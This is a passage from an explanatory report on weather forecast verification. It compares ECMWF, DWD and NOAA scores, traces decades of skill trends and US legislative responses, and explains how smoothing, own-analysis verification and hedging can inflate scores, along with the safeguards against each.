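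| Forecast | Leading centre | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 500 hPa height, both hemispheres, against own analyses | ECMWF | Haiden and colleagues |
| Some upper-air variables on day 1, against radiosondes | DWD, only slightly ahead of ECMWF | Haiden and colleagues |
| 24-hour rain, single forecast | ECMWF from day 2 | Haiden and colleagues |
| Rain, ensemble | ECMWF from day 5, but not earlier | Haiden and colleagues |
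| Temperature at 850 hPa on day 1, ensemble | Japan Meteorological Agency | Haiden and colleagues |
| Temperature at 2 metres, ensemble | DWD up to day 4 | Haiden |
| Wave height and period outside the tropics | ECMWF | Haiden and colleagues |

The ensemble results for rain and surface temperature come from the TIGGE archive, which holds other centres' forecasts on coarser grids than those of the original models. Haiden and colleagues caution that differences in how centres convert their rain forecasts to these grids may affect the short-range scores.

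ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that its Technical Advisory Committee, which represents the states that use its forecasts, noted that ECMWF "does not generally lead over other forecasting centres" in surface variables, especially at shorter lead times. In its full assessment, reproduced in Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025*, the committee singled out short-range precipitation and noted that the November 2024 upgrade had narrowed the gap in two-metre temperature.

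A national weather service could reasonably prefer ECMWF for next week's storm track and DWD for tomorrow's temperature. But it should check the scores for its own stations, because the centre that scores better over a large region may not do so in every valley or on every coast.

Haiden attributes DWD's lead in temperature mainly to "adaptive parameter tuning", which automatically adjusts uncertain settings in the model. ECMWF has been testing a different way to tune such settings, including a setting that controls how much water plants release into the air. It plans to introduce the change in 2027 and expects its temperature forecasts to improve greatly, so DWD's lead may shrink.

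## Tracking progress over decades

One month's scores depend heavily on that month's weather, but many years of scores can show how fast forecasts are improving. Simmons and Hollingsworth showed this with the scores that ECMWF, the Met Office and the American national centre exchanged up to August 2001, using twelve-month averages to remove seasonal differences.

Meteorologists often express long-term gains in accuracy as lead time, as they do with the gap between two centres. A centre has gained a day when its five-day forecasts are as accurate as its four-day forecasts used to be.

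### A day in a decade

By this measure, ECMWF's forecasts for the northern hemisphere gained about one day between 1990 and 2001, for both 500 hPa height and sea-level pressure. Its forecasts for the southern hemisphere gained a day in three years. The other two centres' southern hemisphere forecasts also improved substantially in the late 1990s.

ECMWF's one-day forecasts of 500 hPa height improved especially fast:

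| Hemisphere | Error, year to August 1997 | Error, year to August 2001 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 13.4 m | 9.1 m | 32% |
| Southern | 19.7 m | 10.7 m | 46% |

The errors in the two rows are not directly comparable, because the weather varies more in one hemisphere than in the other. Anomaly correlations allow for this. In the early 1980s, ECMWF's three-day forecasts for the southern hemisphere were only a little better than its five-day forecasts for the northern hemisphere. By 2001, forecasts for the two hemispheres were almost equally good. Simmons and Hollingsworth attribute much of this improvement to satellites.

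Long records can also show where progress is slower than it looks. Between 1981 and 1994, ECMWF's forecasts for a few days ahead became much more accurate, but small errors also grew faster in the newer versions of the model. Longer forecasts therefore improved less than the short-range gains should have allowed.

In the year to August 1999, northern-hemisphere forecasts got worse at both ECMWF and the Met Office, which suggested a shared cause, such as weather that was harder to predict or a loss of observations.

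### The curve up to 2026

The improvement continued after 2001. *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts* (Thorpe et al., 2013) found that the anomaly correlation of ECMWF's six-day forecasts in the northern hemisphere had risen by about 7.5 percentage points per decade.

Haiden and colleagues plot a longer record, beginning in 1981, of the lead time at which the correlation falls below 0.8. This lead time stayed high in the year to mid-2025 but did not clearly increase. In the same year, the RMSE of six-day forecasts reached its lowest level so far in both hemispheres.

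Ensembles have recently improved more than single forecasts. The November 2024 upgrade improved ECMWF's medium-range scores outside the tropics by several per cent. Haiden and Chevallier call it the largest gain in upper-air ensemble scores from a single upgrade since 2011, while the member states' advisory committee called it the largest since another upgrade "several years ago".

Surface forecasts have improved too. ECMWF counts an ensemble temperature forecast as badly wrong if its CRPS is above 5 °C. Over 20 years, the share of such forecasts has fallen from about 7 to 3 per cent.

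The latest gains come partly from AI weather models, which learn from past weather data instead of solving physical equations. In 2025, the AI models that ECMWF runs were about a third of a day ahead of its physics-based model in the upper air. In the 1990s, ECMWF took more than three years to gain that much. On 12 May 2026, ECMWF introduced a new version of its AI ensemble and upgraded its physics-based system.

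### Better forecasts or easier weather

Scores can rise because a centre has improved its system or because the weather has become easier to predict. To separate these causes, ECMWF also makes forecasts with a frozen system, usually the model and analysis method used for a reanalysis. This system is not upgraded, so any change in its scores must come from the weather or the observations. If the operational forecasts improve more than the frozen ones, the difference is a good estimate of the effect of the upgrades.

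*Observations, assimilation and the improvement of global weather prediction* (Simmons, 2003) discusses ERA-40, a reanalysis covering September 1957 to August 2002. ECMWF produced it using a version of its 2001 system with a coarser grid of about 125 kilometres. ECMWF then ran ten-day forecasts from the reanalysis to see how well a modern system would have done with the observations of 1958.

When a later forecasting system was run on observations from the early years, its northern-hemisphere forecasts kept an anomaly correlation of at least 0.6 until about day six. They were considerably better than the forecasts ECMWF actually made in 1980, even though satellite data and many more reports from aircraft and buoys were available by then. For the northern hemisphere, then, two decades of better models and analysis methods improved forecasts more than the new observations that had arrived by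 1980.

The comparison may make the 1958 forecasts look slightly better than they were, because an analysis made from few observations stays especially close to the model's own forecast. Observations also clearly helped, because the frozen system's scores generally improved from 1958 to 2001, even though the number of radiosonde reports fell from 45,478 in March 1958 to 36,312 in March 1997.

The weather still caused large differences between years. Among the years Simmons had completed, 1981 had the best scores at longer lead times. The frozen system also did relatively badly in 1999, so ECMWF's upgrades did not cause that year's poor forecasts.

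Another check uses the trials that ECMWF runs before each upgrade, in which the old and new systems forecast the same dates. Suppose the one-day error is 13 metres and two upgrades reduce it by 1.0 and 0.5 metres in trials. If the weather is equally predictable afterwards, the error should fall to 11.5 metres. A fall to 10 metres would suggest that easier weather or better observations had helped.

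Simmons and Hollingsworth made this calculation for all the main changes from November 1997 to November 2000. The first was 4D-Var, an analysis method that adjusts the starting conditions of a short model run until the run fits the observations made during it. The errors they calculated from the trials matched the actual errors very closely in both hemispheres. They concluded that the improvement in short-range forecasts was overwhelmingly due to the upgrades rather than to weather that was easier to predict.

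A simpler check is the persistence forecast, which assumes that the weather will stay as it is. Its errors grow when the weather changes more. In the northern hemisphere, ECMWF's six-day error fell in the year to mid-2025 even though the persistence error rose, which makes the improvement more convincing. In the southern hemisphere, the persistence error fell, which probably helped ECMWF's score.

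ECMWF now uses ERA5, a newer reanalysis, as its main frozen reference. ERA5 provides a single forecast, so to compare it with the ensemble, ECMWF places a bell-shaped distribution around it, based on its errors over the previous 30 days.

Comparison with the reference, ERA5, has helped to explain both bad and good results. ECMWF's scores for rain began to fall in 2022, but so did ERA5's, which suggested that the weather was the cause. In 2025 the average error in the position of tropical cyclones three days ahead reached a record low of just under 150 kilometres. But ECMWF's advantage over ERA5 had hardly changed for several years, so the record was partly due to a season of more predictable storms.

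### The apparent pause after 2009

From the end of 2009, ECMWF's anomaly correlation for the northern hemisphere stopped rising for more than three years. This was puzzling, because ECMWF had introduced several upgrades and all of them had improved forecasts in trials.

Thorpe's team started with the formula that links the anomaly correlation to the RMSE and the activity, which is the typical size of the anomalies. For six-day forecasts, a typical activity of 94 metres and a typical RMSE of 53 metres give a correlation of 0.84. If the activity rises to 100 metres and the RMSE stays the same, the correlation rises to 0.86. Without the extra activity, ECMWF would have to cut the RMSE to about 50 metres to get the same gain.

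The atmosphere was unusually active from mid-2009 to mid-2011. In the winter of 2009–10 and again in December 2010, pressure was persistently high over the Arctic and low further south, a pattern known as the negative phase of the Arctic Oscillation. The three measures then changed as follows:

| Period | Activity | RMSE | Anomaly correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2009 | Rose rapidly | Fell | Rose sharply |
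| Mid-2011 | Fell rapidly | Fell rapidly | Changed little |
| Mid-2011 to end of 2012 | Changed little | Changed little | Changed little |

The "pause" therefore began from an unusually high point. When the activity dropped in 2011, the correlation should have dropped too, but smaller errors made up for it. The pause was barely noticeable in the RMSE chart.

ERA-Interim, the frozen system ECMWF was then using, supports this explanation. Its model version dated from 2006–07, but its correlation also jumped in 2009 and fell back after mid-2011. ECMWF's operational forecasts moved further ahead of ERA-Interim during the pause. Their skill relative to ERA5 also rises steadily from 2009 to 2025 in a more recent ECMWF chart.

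The averaging method made the start of the pause look more dramatic. Each point on the curve averaged the twelve months around it, so the improved scores after ECMWF introduced a finer model grid in January 2010 were already raising the curve in the second half of 2009. Simmons and Hollingsworth avoided this by averaging each month with the eleven before it, so an upgrade affected their curve only from the month it began.

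ERA-Interim's correlation rose by about 1.5 percentage points per decade, which Thorpe's team attributed mostly to better observations. Subtracting this from the operational trend of 7.5 points leaves about 6 points for upgrades. This probably understates the contribution of observations, because the 6 points include gains from new kinds of satellite instrument that an old system cannot fully use.

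Thorpe's team therefore recommended a frozen system as close as possible to the operational one, with at least ten years of past forecasts and new ones in near-real time. A frozen system also has to be replaced eventually, and when ECMWF replaced ERA-Interim with ERA5, the baseline for its comparisons changed.

### What breaks a long series

Changes in how centres calculate scores can also look like progress or decline. A finer verification grid includes smaller weather features, which are harder to predict, so the error may rise. A new climatology changes the anomaly correlation but not the RMSE. If only the correlation jumps in the month of the change, the new climatology is probably the cause.

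Changes in station lists can also distort trends, and this is harder to notice. If more stations start reporting from the subtropics, where pressure varies less, the average error falls even if the forecasts haven't improved. Simmons and Hollingsworth warn that changing numbers of stations make trends hard to interpret where radiosondes are sparse.

Centres can repair such a break by scoring the same forecasts under both the old and new rules for a time. Suppose a centre's average error under the old rules was 52.0 metres last year, and this year it is 50.0 metres under the old rules and 48.5 under the new ones. Joining the two series without an overlap would show an improvement of 7 per cent, but the forecasts improved by only 4 per cent, and the rest comes from the new rules.

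To make one continuous curve, the centre can multiply all its older errors by 48.5/50.0, or 0.97. Last year's error then becomes 50.4 metres. The centre needs a separate factor for each region, variable and lead time. The overlap should last at least a year, because the effect of new rules can differ between summer and winter. WMO's plan for the 2011 rule changes allowed about six months of old and new files side by side, which would have missed half the seasons.

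A single factor also becomes less reliable further back, when the models were different. Rescoring the old forecasts avoids this problem if the centre has kept them.

Some breaks in a long record are harmless. Since November 2024, ECMWF has used the ensemble's control forecast instead of a separate high-resolution forecast in its long-term score curves. That month's upgrade made the two forecasts bit-for-bit identical, so the switch caused no jump.

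The May 2026 upgrade was more complicated because ECMWF also used its new analysis as the starting point for other developers' AI models. According to ECMWF's *Farewell to the external AI models*, it ran these models from a test version of the new analysis for the two months to 20 March and scored them against that analysis too. It could then see the effect on their scores before the change became operational.

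### Did the exchange cause the progress?

Kalnay, Lord and McPherson (1998), in *Maturity of Operational Numerical Weather Prediction*, argued that centres working alongside one another improve faster than a single centre would, because of "friendly competition and information sharing". They also wrote that better forecasts require better models, better observations and better methods of combining the two, all of which usually depend on more powerful computers.

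It is hard to test how much competition added, because the leading centres all take part in the exchange and no similar group worked in isolation. The exchange did not start the improvement. Kalnay and her colleagues estimated that forecast skill at least doubled in the two decades to 1998, a period that began well before the monthly exchange.

There is better evidence that shared information helped. In the late 1990s, the Met Office and the American centre both reported benefits from variational analysis methods and from using satellites' raw measurements directly, as ECMWF was doing. Over the same decade, the three centres' analyses became much more alike. But scientists could not have learned these methods from scores alone. They also needed papers, shared satellite data and one another's forecasts.

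A centre can see from a table of scores that it is behind other centres in the southern hemisphere, but to find out why, its scientists need to see where and when its forecasts differ from the others'. Simmons, for example, studied differences between ECMWF's and the Met Office's analyses and forecasts to learn about their analysis methods.

The exchange probably helped most by showing centres where they were behind and giving them evidence for their budget requests. Forecasts improved through changes such as 4D-Var, whose effects ECMWF could measure in its own trials without other centres' scores.

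### How the comparison reached Congress

Comparisons between centres have influenced policy most clearly in the United States. In October 2012, Hurricane Sandy turned sharply west and struck the East Coast. ECMWF's model had predicted the turn, while early American forecasts showed the storm weakening over the Atlantic.

In *Restoring U.S. Leadership in Weather Forecasting Part I* (2013), a hearing record from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, subcommittee chairman Chris Stewart said Hurricane Sandy had made clear that the American model had fallen behind Europe's, as he said many meteorologists had known for years. Congress had already provided more than $20 million after the storm for better models and computers.

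The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the American centre, defended its record. In *Restoring U.S. Leadership in Weather Forecasting, Part 2*, its acting head, Sullivan (2013), pointed out that NOAA had accurately forecast Sandy's track four days before landfall, and argued that better forecasts required progress in observations, research, computer models and staff together. At another appearance before Congress, reported by Dupree, Sullivan was unfamiliar with figures that ranked the American model fourth but accepted that there was work to do to catch up.

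One storm cannot show which model is better. The exchange and similar comparisons supplied stronger evidence, but Sandy was what got Congress to act.

The result was the Weather Research and Forecasting Innovation Act, which became law in April 2017. The text in the Congressional Record (*Weather Research and Forecasting Innovation Act of 2017*, 2017) requires NOAA to issue a yearly plan to "restore and maintain United States leadership" in computer forecasting. The plan must describe NOAA's goals for forecast skill and its progress towards them. In the House debate, the bill's sponsor, Frank Lucas, complained that Americans routinely relied on other countries' forecasts.

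That requirement seems to have had little effect. In *The Weather Research and Forecasting Innovation Act of 2017*, a review for Congress, Lipiec (2024) found NOAA's plans for tornado and hurricane forecasting but could not locate the leadership plan.

Congress tried again in January 2019 with a law establishing the Earth Prediction Innovation Center (EPIC), which was to let universities and companies help develop NOAA's models. The US Code now includes "reclaiming and maintaining international leadership" among the aims of NOAA's weather research. According to NOAA (2022), EPIC was to improve global forecasts for seven to ten days ahead in its first phase, a range in which ECMWF has long been strong.

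In the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *A Task of EPIC Proportions* (2020), the meteorologist Cliff Mass ranked NOAA's global model "third or fourth in skill" and said it was not catching up. Witnesses at the November 2019 hearing on EPIC blamed the gap on organisation more than on a lack of science. NOAA, NASA, the Navy and a national research centre were all developing separate models. The Air Force had dropped the American global model in 2015 and adopted the British one.

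Researchers at NOAA also had less computing capacity to test improvements. Schwarber (2019) reported in *NOAA Betting on 'EPIC' to Drive US Weather Forecast Innovation* that ECMWF had five times as much computing power for research as for daily forecasts, while NOAA had about the same amount for each. At the same workshop, the head of a consortium of American universities said the money spent after Hurricane Sandy had not improved US forecasts.

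In March 2026, a Senate committee approved a bill to renew the 2017 law (Davidson 2026, *Senate panel approves broad weather forecasting package*). On 28 May, the American Geophysical Union wrote to congressional leaders in support (Bergstrom 2026, *AGU endorses the Weather Act*).

The comparison with ECMWF shaped American laws and programmes, but there is little sign that they have closed the gap. ECMWF's lead over other centres in medium-range upper-air forecasts grew again in 2025.

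A ranking can also hide how much a country's forecasts have improved. In 2013 Sullivan told Congress that NOAA's five-day temperature forecasts were as accurate as its three-day forecasts had been 20 years earlier. That is a gain of one day per decade, the same rate that Simmons and Hollingsworth found for ECMWF's forecasts of the northern hemisphere. Better satellites, computers and analysis methods were improving forecasts on both sides of the Atlantic. Some of NOAA's gain may have come from ECMWF, because American forecasters also use its model.

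## How a score can improve when the forecast does not

Centres have reason to want better verification scores, which can affect their reputation and budget. Usually they have to make better forecasts to get them. But some scores also improve when forecasts become smoother, or when a centre's analysis stays closer to its own model, and neither change necessarily helps the people who use the forecasts.

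### Why smoothing lowers the error

Suppose a centre multiplies all its forecast anomalies by a factor a before scoring them. If a is 0.6, a forecast of 100 metres above normal becomes 60 metres above normal. F is the standard deviation of the original forecast anomalies (the forecast activity), A is that of the analysed anomalies, and r is the anomaly correlation. If there is no mean error, the mean squared error is:

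MSE = a²F² + A² − 2arFA

As a changes, this has a slope of 2aF² − 2rFA. The slope is zero, and the error is smallest, when:

a = r × A / F

Putting this value back into the formula gives a minimum of A²(1 − r²).

If F = A = 1 and r = 0.6, the traditional limit of a useful forecast, the unaltered forecast has an MSE of 1 + 1 − 1.2 = 0.8 and an RMSE of 0.89. Multiplying the forecast anomalies by 0.6, the best factor, lowers the RMSE to 0.80. At Geer's rate of about 20 per cent per day of lead time, this 11 per cent reduction equals roughly half a day. The anomaly correlation stays at 0.6, because multiplying every anomaly by the same number doesn't change the pattern. But the activity falls to 0.6, so the highs and lows on the map are 40 per cent weaker.

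The gain depends on how predictable the weather is:

| Anomaly correlation | Original RMSE | Lowest RMSE after damping | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.200 | 0.199 | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.447 | 0.436 | 2.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.894 | 0.800 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 1.183 | 0.954 | 19% |
| 0 | 1.414 | 1.000 | 29% |

Damping therefore makes almost no difference on the first day but a large one in the second week. When the correlation is zero, the best factor is also zero, and the centre would issue the climatology.

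A good physics-based model keeps producing realistic highs and lows even after it can no longer predict their positions correctly. In its 2015 guide, ECMWF calls too little variability "bad" in a model but "good" in a forecast that a centre has adjusted for its users.

Sharp forecasts do badly partly because of the "double penalty". If a model predicts a low 100 metres deep but puts it one grid point too far east, it makes a 100-metre error where it forecast the low and another where the low was. A model that predicts no low makes only the second error, so its RMSE is 29 per cent smaller. *The WGNE survey of verification methods for numerical prediction of weather elements* (Bougeault, 2003), prepared for WMO's working group on numerical experimentation, reported that high-resolution models could score worse than coarse ones for this reason, although forecasters agreed that the sharper forecasts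 were very useful.

Smoothing can also raise the anomaly correlation if it removes some features and keeps others. Suppose large weather systems account for 80 per cent of the variance, and the forecast anomalies for them correlate at 0.8 with the analysis. Small features account for the other 20 per cent, and the model can't predict them at all. The overall correlation is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If the centre filters the small features out of its forecast, the correlation rises to 0.72 and the RMSE falls by 15 per cent, although the forecast of the large systems is unchanged. The activity falls by only 11 per cent.

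### Why an ensemble mean scores well

Averaging the members of an ensemble has a similar effect. After several days, small features appear in different places in different members, so they mostly cancel in the average, while features that the members share remain. ECMWF reported that in the year to June 2024, its ensemble mean was almost two days ahead of an individual member in forecasts of 500 hPa height. A member's correlation on day 7 was about the same as the mean's on day 9.

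The gain is easy to calculate for an ideal ensemble, in which the real weather behaves like one more member. Each member then has the same correlation, r, with the weather as with the other members. If A = 1, the average of very many members has an activity of √r, a correlation of √r with the weather and an MSE of 1 − r.

To find out whether such a gain reflects more knowledge of the weather, Bonavita and Geer (2025), in *Forecast verification using Information and Noise*, divide the error into two parts. They adapted the method from work by Feng, Toth and colleagues in 2024. The information error measures how far the forecast falls short of, or overshoots, the anomaly pattern that actually occurred. The noise error comes from forecast features unrelated to that pattern. If there is no mean error, the formulas are:

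Information error = |A − rF|

Noise error = F√(1 − r²)

RMSE² = information error² + noise error²

The table applies them to a forecast with a correlation of 0.6.

| Forecast | Activity | Correlation | RMSE | Information error | Noise error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Same forecast multiplied by 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Mean of a large, ideal ensemble | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

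Multiplying the forecast by 0.6 reduces the noise but also weakens the part that was right. The ensemble mean has the same information error as the single forecast but less noise. Damping it further would not improve its RMSE.

Bonavita and Geer found that in ECMWF's ensemble forecasts from October 2023 to January 2024, the ensemble mean had practically the same information error as the individual members. The control forecast did better than both by this measure, with an advantage of 18 to 24 hours of lead time between days 5 and 10 in the northern hemisphere. Yet on day 10 the mean had the higher correlation, above 0.7 compared with about 0.6 for the control forecast. The part of the forecast that matched the actual anomaly pattern was smaller in the mean (56 metres) than in the control forecast (64 metres).

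The ensemble mean is still the right choice when someone needs a single number with the smallest expected error, and ECMWF recommends it for practical forecasting. But averaging 50 storms in slightly different places produces one broad, shallow low, so anyone who needs to know how deep a storm could become should look at the individual members.

The exchange can use both ensemble means and single runs fairly as long as centres label them correctly. A centre that submitted its ensemble mean as a deterministic forecast would gain up to two days of lead time over a rival's single run and would break WMO's rules.

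### Smoothing that nobody intended

A model can also become smoother because its developers are trying to improve it. They compare the errors of the old and new versions, and a change that reduces activity has an advantage in that comparison. AI weather models that learn by minimizing squared error have the same tendency. Bonavita and Geer describe three changes that ECMWF tested in its physics-based system:

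| Change tested | RMSE | Activity | Information error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less vertical mixing in the stratosphere, winter 2020–21 | Mixed results outside the tropics, with some increases | Rose | Little sign of the increases |
| Adjustment to the time-stepping method, winter 2021–22 | Fell in the stratosphere | Fell in the same places | Rose in parts of the southern stratosphere |
| Data from a satellite instrument called ATMS, winter 2022–23 | Fell | Almost unchanged | Fell |

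The old model had too much vertical mixing, which blurred real contrasts in wind and temperature. Reducing the mixing made the forecasts more realistic, but a developer who looked only at the RMSE might have rejected the change.

The time-stepping adjustment is harder to judge. Part of its lower RMSE came from weaker activity, but it also brought the model's short forecasts closer to satellite observations, so it probably did more than smooth the forecasts. Bonavita and Geer recommend further investigation. The satellite data reduced both kinds of error without changing the activity, as a real improvement should.

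### The advantage of one's own analysis

When a centre verifies forecasts against its own analysis, errors that the two have in common cancel out. If c is the correlation between the errors of the forecast and those of the analysis, then:

Apparent MSE = true forecast MSE + analysis MSE − 2c × true forecast RMSE × analysis RMSE

Suppose the forecast has a true error of 10 metres and the analysis has an error of 6 metres. If the errors are unrelated, the apparent error is 11.7 metres, and the forecast looks worse than it is. If their correlation is 0.6, the apparent error is only 8 metres.

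The errors are related because the analysis starts from a short forecast by the same model and keeps many of that forecast's errors where there are few observations. *"Twin-analysis" verification* (Hotta, Kadowaki and colleagues, 2020) points out that, in the extreme case, a centre that used no observations would get a perfect score, since its analysis would just be its own forecast.

The opposite can happen when a centre adds observations in a poorly observed region. The analysis moves away from the model and closer to the truth, but the forecasts can appear to get worse.

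Hotta and colleagues measured this advantage at the Japan Meteorological Agency. They ran the agency's analysis system twice with the same model and observations, but started the two runs from different first guesses well before the test period. They verified the forecasts from one run against its own analyses and against those from the other run. Any difference in the scores had to come from the choice of analysis, because the forecasts were the same.

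The forecasts scored better against their own analyses. The advantage lasted about a day for 500 hPa height, and three days or more for temperature at 850 hPa and humidity at 700 hPa. In one-day forecasts of 500 hPa height, the advantage was about as large as the effect of adding or removing a satellite instrument that measures temperature. This probably understates the problem, because both runs used the same model and had the same systematic errors.

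In a simulation, researchers can compare forecasts with a known truth. *Spectral analysis of forecast error investigated with an observing system simulation experiment* (2015) describes a NASA test in which a long run of an ECMWF model stood in for the real atmosphere. The researchers took artificial observations from this run and fed them into a different model, which produced analyses and forecasts for July and August.

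Verification against the system's own analyses significantly underestimated forecast errors for up to 48 hours. For humidity in the lower atmosphere, the apparent squared error after one day was only 25 to 50 per cent of the true value, so the RMSE was about 50 to 70 per cent of its true value. The exact figures depend on the models in the experiment, but the Japanese result also showed that humidity is especially affected.

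The advantage would matter less for rankings if it were the same for every centre. But Hamill (2013), in *Estimating analysis error statistics using the TIGGE database*, compared a year of analyses from five centres and found very large differences, some random and some systematic, for many common variables. After seeing the British and Japanese studies of such differences in May 2012, WMO's coordination group encouraged other centres to estimate how uncertain their analyses were.

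A centre's score can also improve if its analysis is too smooth. If its forecast and analysed anomalies are both 10 per cent too weak, and the correlation stays the same, its RMSE is 10 per cent lower.

Some comparisons depend little on the choice of reference. *Comparing TIGGE multi-model forecasts with reforecast-calibrated ECMWF ensemble forecasts* reports that its conclusions changed only slightly when the forecasts were verified against observations or either of two reanalyses. However, those ECMWF forecasts had been corrected for systematic errors, while the exchange uses raw forecasts.

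*Verification against perturbed analyses and observations* (Bowler, Cullen and Piccolo, 2015) proposes a partial solution for centres that produce an ensemble of analyses. The centre verifies its forecast against a randomly chosen member of the ensemble instead of its best analysis. The extra random error in that member can compensate for the errors that the forecast and analysis share.

Under ideal conditions, verifying a forecast against a perturbed analysis gives the same RMSE as verifying it against the truth. For this to hold, the centre needs a large ensemble with the right spread and an analysis method that combines the data optimally. The result also applies only to the short forecast that went into the analysis. Bowler and colleagues still conclude that a perturbed analysis is the better reference in most cases.

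### Choosing what to score

A centre could also concentrate on the scores that people notice most. One of ECMWF's main headline scores, for example, is the anomaly correlation for 500 hPa height in the northern hemisphere. ECMWF leads in the upper air and is weaker near the ground, as one would expect if it concentrated on such scores. This isn't proof, because surface forecasts also depend on local terrain, soil and vegetation, and the German service has a specific method that helps its surface forecasts.

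Selective reporting could be more effective at improving a score. Suppose a forecast has an RMSE of 40 metres on 28 days of a month and 80 metres on the other two. The monthly figure is 43.8 metres, but if the files for the two bad days go missing, it is 40 metres, an apparent improvement of 9 per cent. Daily scores would reveal a gap that a monthly average can hide. There is no sign that anyone left out the missing Canadian polar forecasts of 2009 on purpose.

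For surface weather, a centre could leave out stations where its model does badly. A user who then compares centres only at the stations they have all scored excludes those difficult stations for every centre, so the comparison doesn't reveal the model's poor forecasts there.

How observations are treated can greatly change a score without anyone intending to mislead. Bougeault describes a test of ECMWF's rain forecasts in Europe, where rain gauges far outnumbered model grid boxes. Averaging all the gauges in each box, instead of using the nearest weather station, dramatically improved the scores, especially for very light rain. The forecasts were the same, and the new scores were arguably fairer because a model's rainfall represents a whole grid box.

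Scores against analyses on the 1.5° grid also do not measure fine detail. The required procedure discards every feature shorter than about 333 kilometres from a spectral forecast, so a centre could remove those features itself without changing these scores. If the features were hard to predict, removing them could improve the radiosonde scores, though this is only a theoretical way for a centre to raise its scores.

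The common grid makes comparisons between coarse and fine models fairer. Bougeault notes that averaging a high-resolution forecast before scoring it can show that it is better than a coarse one. But if a centre smooths the forecast it gives to users, intense weather appears less often than it should.

### Hedging

Hedging means issuing a forecast that differs from what one believes in order to get a better score. In the invented year of rain forecasts, for example, a forecaster who predicted rain every day would have a hit rate of 100 per cent, but 71 per cent of the forecasts would be false alarms.

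A forecaster can also hedge the threat score. Changing one day's forecast from "no rain" to "rain" turns a miss into a hit if it rains and adds a false alarm if it stays dry. With a threat score of 0.57, the change raises the score on average whenever the chance of rain is above 0.57 / 1.57, or 36 per cent. A forecaster who wants the best threat score will therefore predict rain on some days that are more likely to be dry.

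Predicting an event too often isn't always dishonest. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives the example of fog at airports, where failing to forecast it can have such serious consequences that many false alarms are justified.

For probabilities, the solution is a proper score, which gives forecasters the best expected result when they state the probabilities they believe. The table shows what happens when a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70 per cent:

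| Stated probability | Expected absolute error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Lower is better in both columns. The forecaster gets the best expected absolute error by exaggerating and stating 100 per cent. The Brier score is proper, which means that the forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If q is the believed probability and p is the stated one, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on what the forecaster states, and it is zero when p equals q.

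The CRPS, which WMO requires for ensembles, is also proper. It adds up squared differences like those in the Brier score over every possible threshold, so exaggerating at any threshold makes the expected score worse. The area under the ROC curve depends only on how the forecasts rank the days, so it does not penalize exaggeration that leaves that ranking unchanged.

Deliberate hedging is less of a concern for ensembles than for human forecasters because ensemble probabilities come from counting members. To hedge them, a centre would have to change the ensemble or the submitted files.

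### Safeguards and their limits

The exchange has several protections, but each covers only some of the problems:

| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Radiosonde scores | Gains from a centre's own analysis | Few stations over oceans, different screening at each centre, and smoothing can still lower the RMSE |
| Several scores, levels and regions | Tuning to one headline number | Smoothing can improve the RMSE and the anomaly correlation together |
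| Proper scores | Hedged probabilities | They don't apply to yes/no forecasts, and they also improve when a centre corrects its probabilities without learning more about the weather |
| Activity measures | Hidden smoothing | WMO only recommends them |

Scores work best together when they favour different forecasts. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance of no rain and a 40 per cent chance of 10 millimetres. A forecast of zero has the lowest expected absolute error, at 4 millimetres, and an RMSE of 6.3 millimetres. Raising the forecast to 4 millimetres reduces the RMSE to its minimum of 4.9 millimetres but increases the expected absolute error to 4.8 millimetres. A centre that tunes its forecasts to one of these scores therefore does worse on the other.

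Activity is the most direct check on smoothing. Richardson and Mittermaier list the activity scores among the additions that WMO's Congress approved in 2011. If a centre sends its activity scores, the lead centre can calculate the information and noise errors without further data. Bonavita and Geer suggest counting a lower RMSE as an improvement only if the information error has not risen.

Even if a centre doesn't send its forecast activity, the lead centre can look for signs of damping in the mandatory scores. For a given correlation r, no forecast can have an RMSE below A√(1 − r²), where A is the activity of the analysis. A forecast with realistic activity should have an RMSE close to A√(2(1 − r)). With A = 1 and r = 0.6, these values are 0.80 and 0.89, so an RMSE near 0.80 would suggest that the forecast is too smooth. The lead centre could take A from another centre's figures, since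 all centres analyse the same atmosphere. This works best with daily scores, because monthly RMSEs and correlations are averaged in different ways.

Even if reporting activity were mandatory, readers would need to check it alongside the other scores. A centre could multiply its forecast by 0.6 and then add random noise to bring the activity back to 1. But the noise would lower the correlation from 0.6 to 0.36 and raise the RMSE to 1.13, so the trick would be obvious to anyone who checked those scores.

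The information error has limits too. It also responds to systematic errors. Bonavita and Geer calculated it against analyses, so a change in the observing system can alter the reference as well as the forecast. In such cases, they prefer to verify against independent observations.

### Why open cheating seems rare

The documented cases involve test results, unequal references and missing data. None shows a centre deliberately falsifying its scores. This is only weak evidence that cheating is rare, because the lead centre doesn't recompute the upper-air scores. If a centre reported errors 1 or 2 per cent too low, other centres might attribute the difference to its analysis or its scoring program.

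Falsifying scores by a large amount would be much riskier. Many forecasts are available outside the centres that make them, including the ensembles in the TIGGE archive, so other scientists can calculate their own scores. Forecasters at national weather services also look at the maps every day, and they would soon notice if a centre's storms were always too weak by day 8, whatever the RMSE was.

Smoothing the model itself would also hurt the centre, because the model's short forecasts go into the next analysis. The centre could avoid this by smoothing only the copy it scores, but its published forecasts would then no longer match its reported results.

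The benefits of cheating are also probably small. There is no prize for leading the monthly chart, and the American experience suggests that a badly predicted hurricane attracts more political attention than years of scores. A centre caught inventing results could lose the trust of the services that use its forecasts and of the scientists it works with.

Concern for reputation does less to prevent misleading score gains when a team is optimizing honestly. A team that chooses the model version with the lowest RMSE may not realize that part of the gain comes from weaker highs and lows in the forecasts.

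## Admitting AI weather models to the exchange

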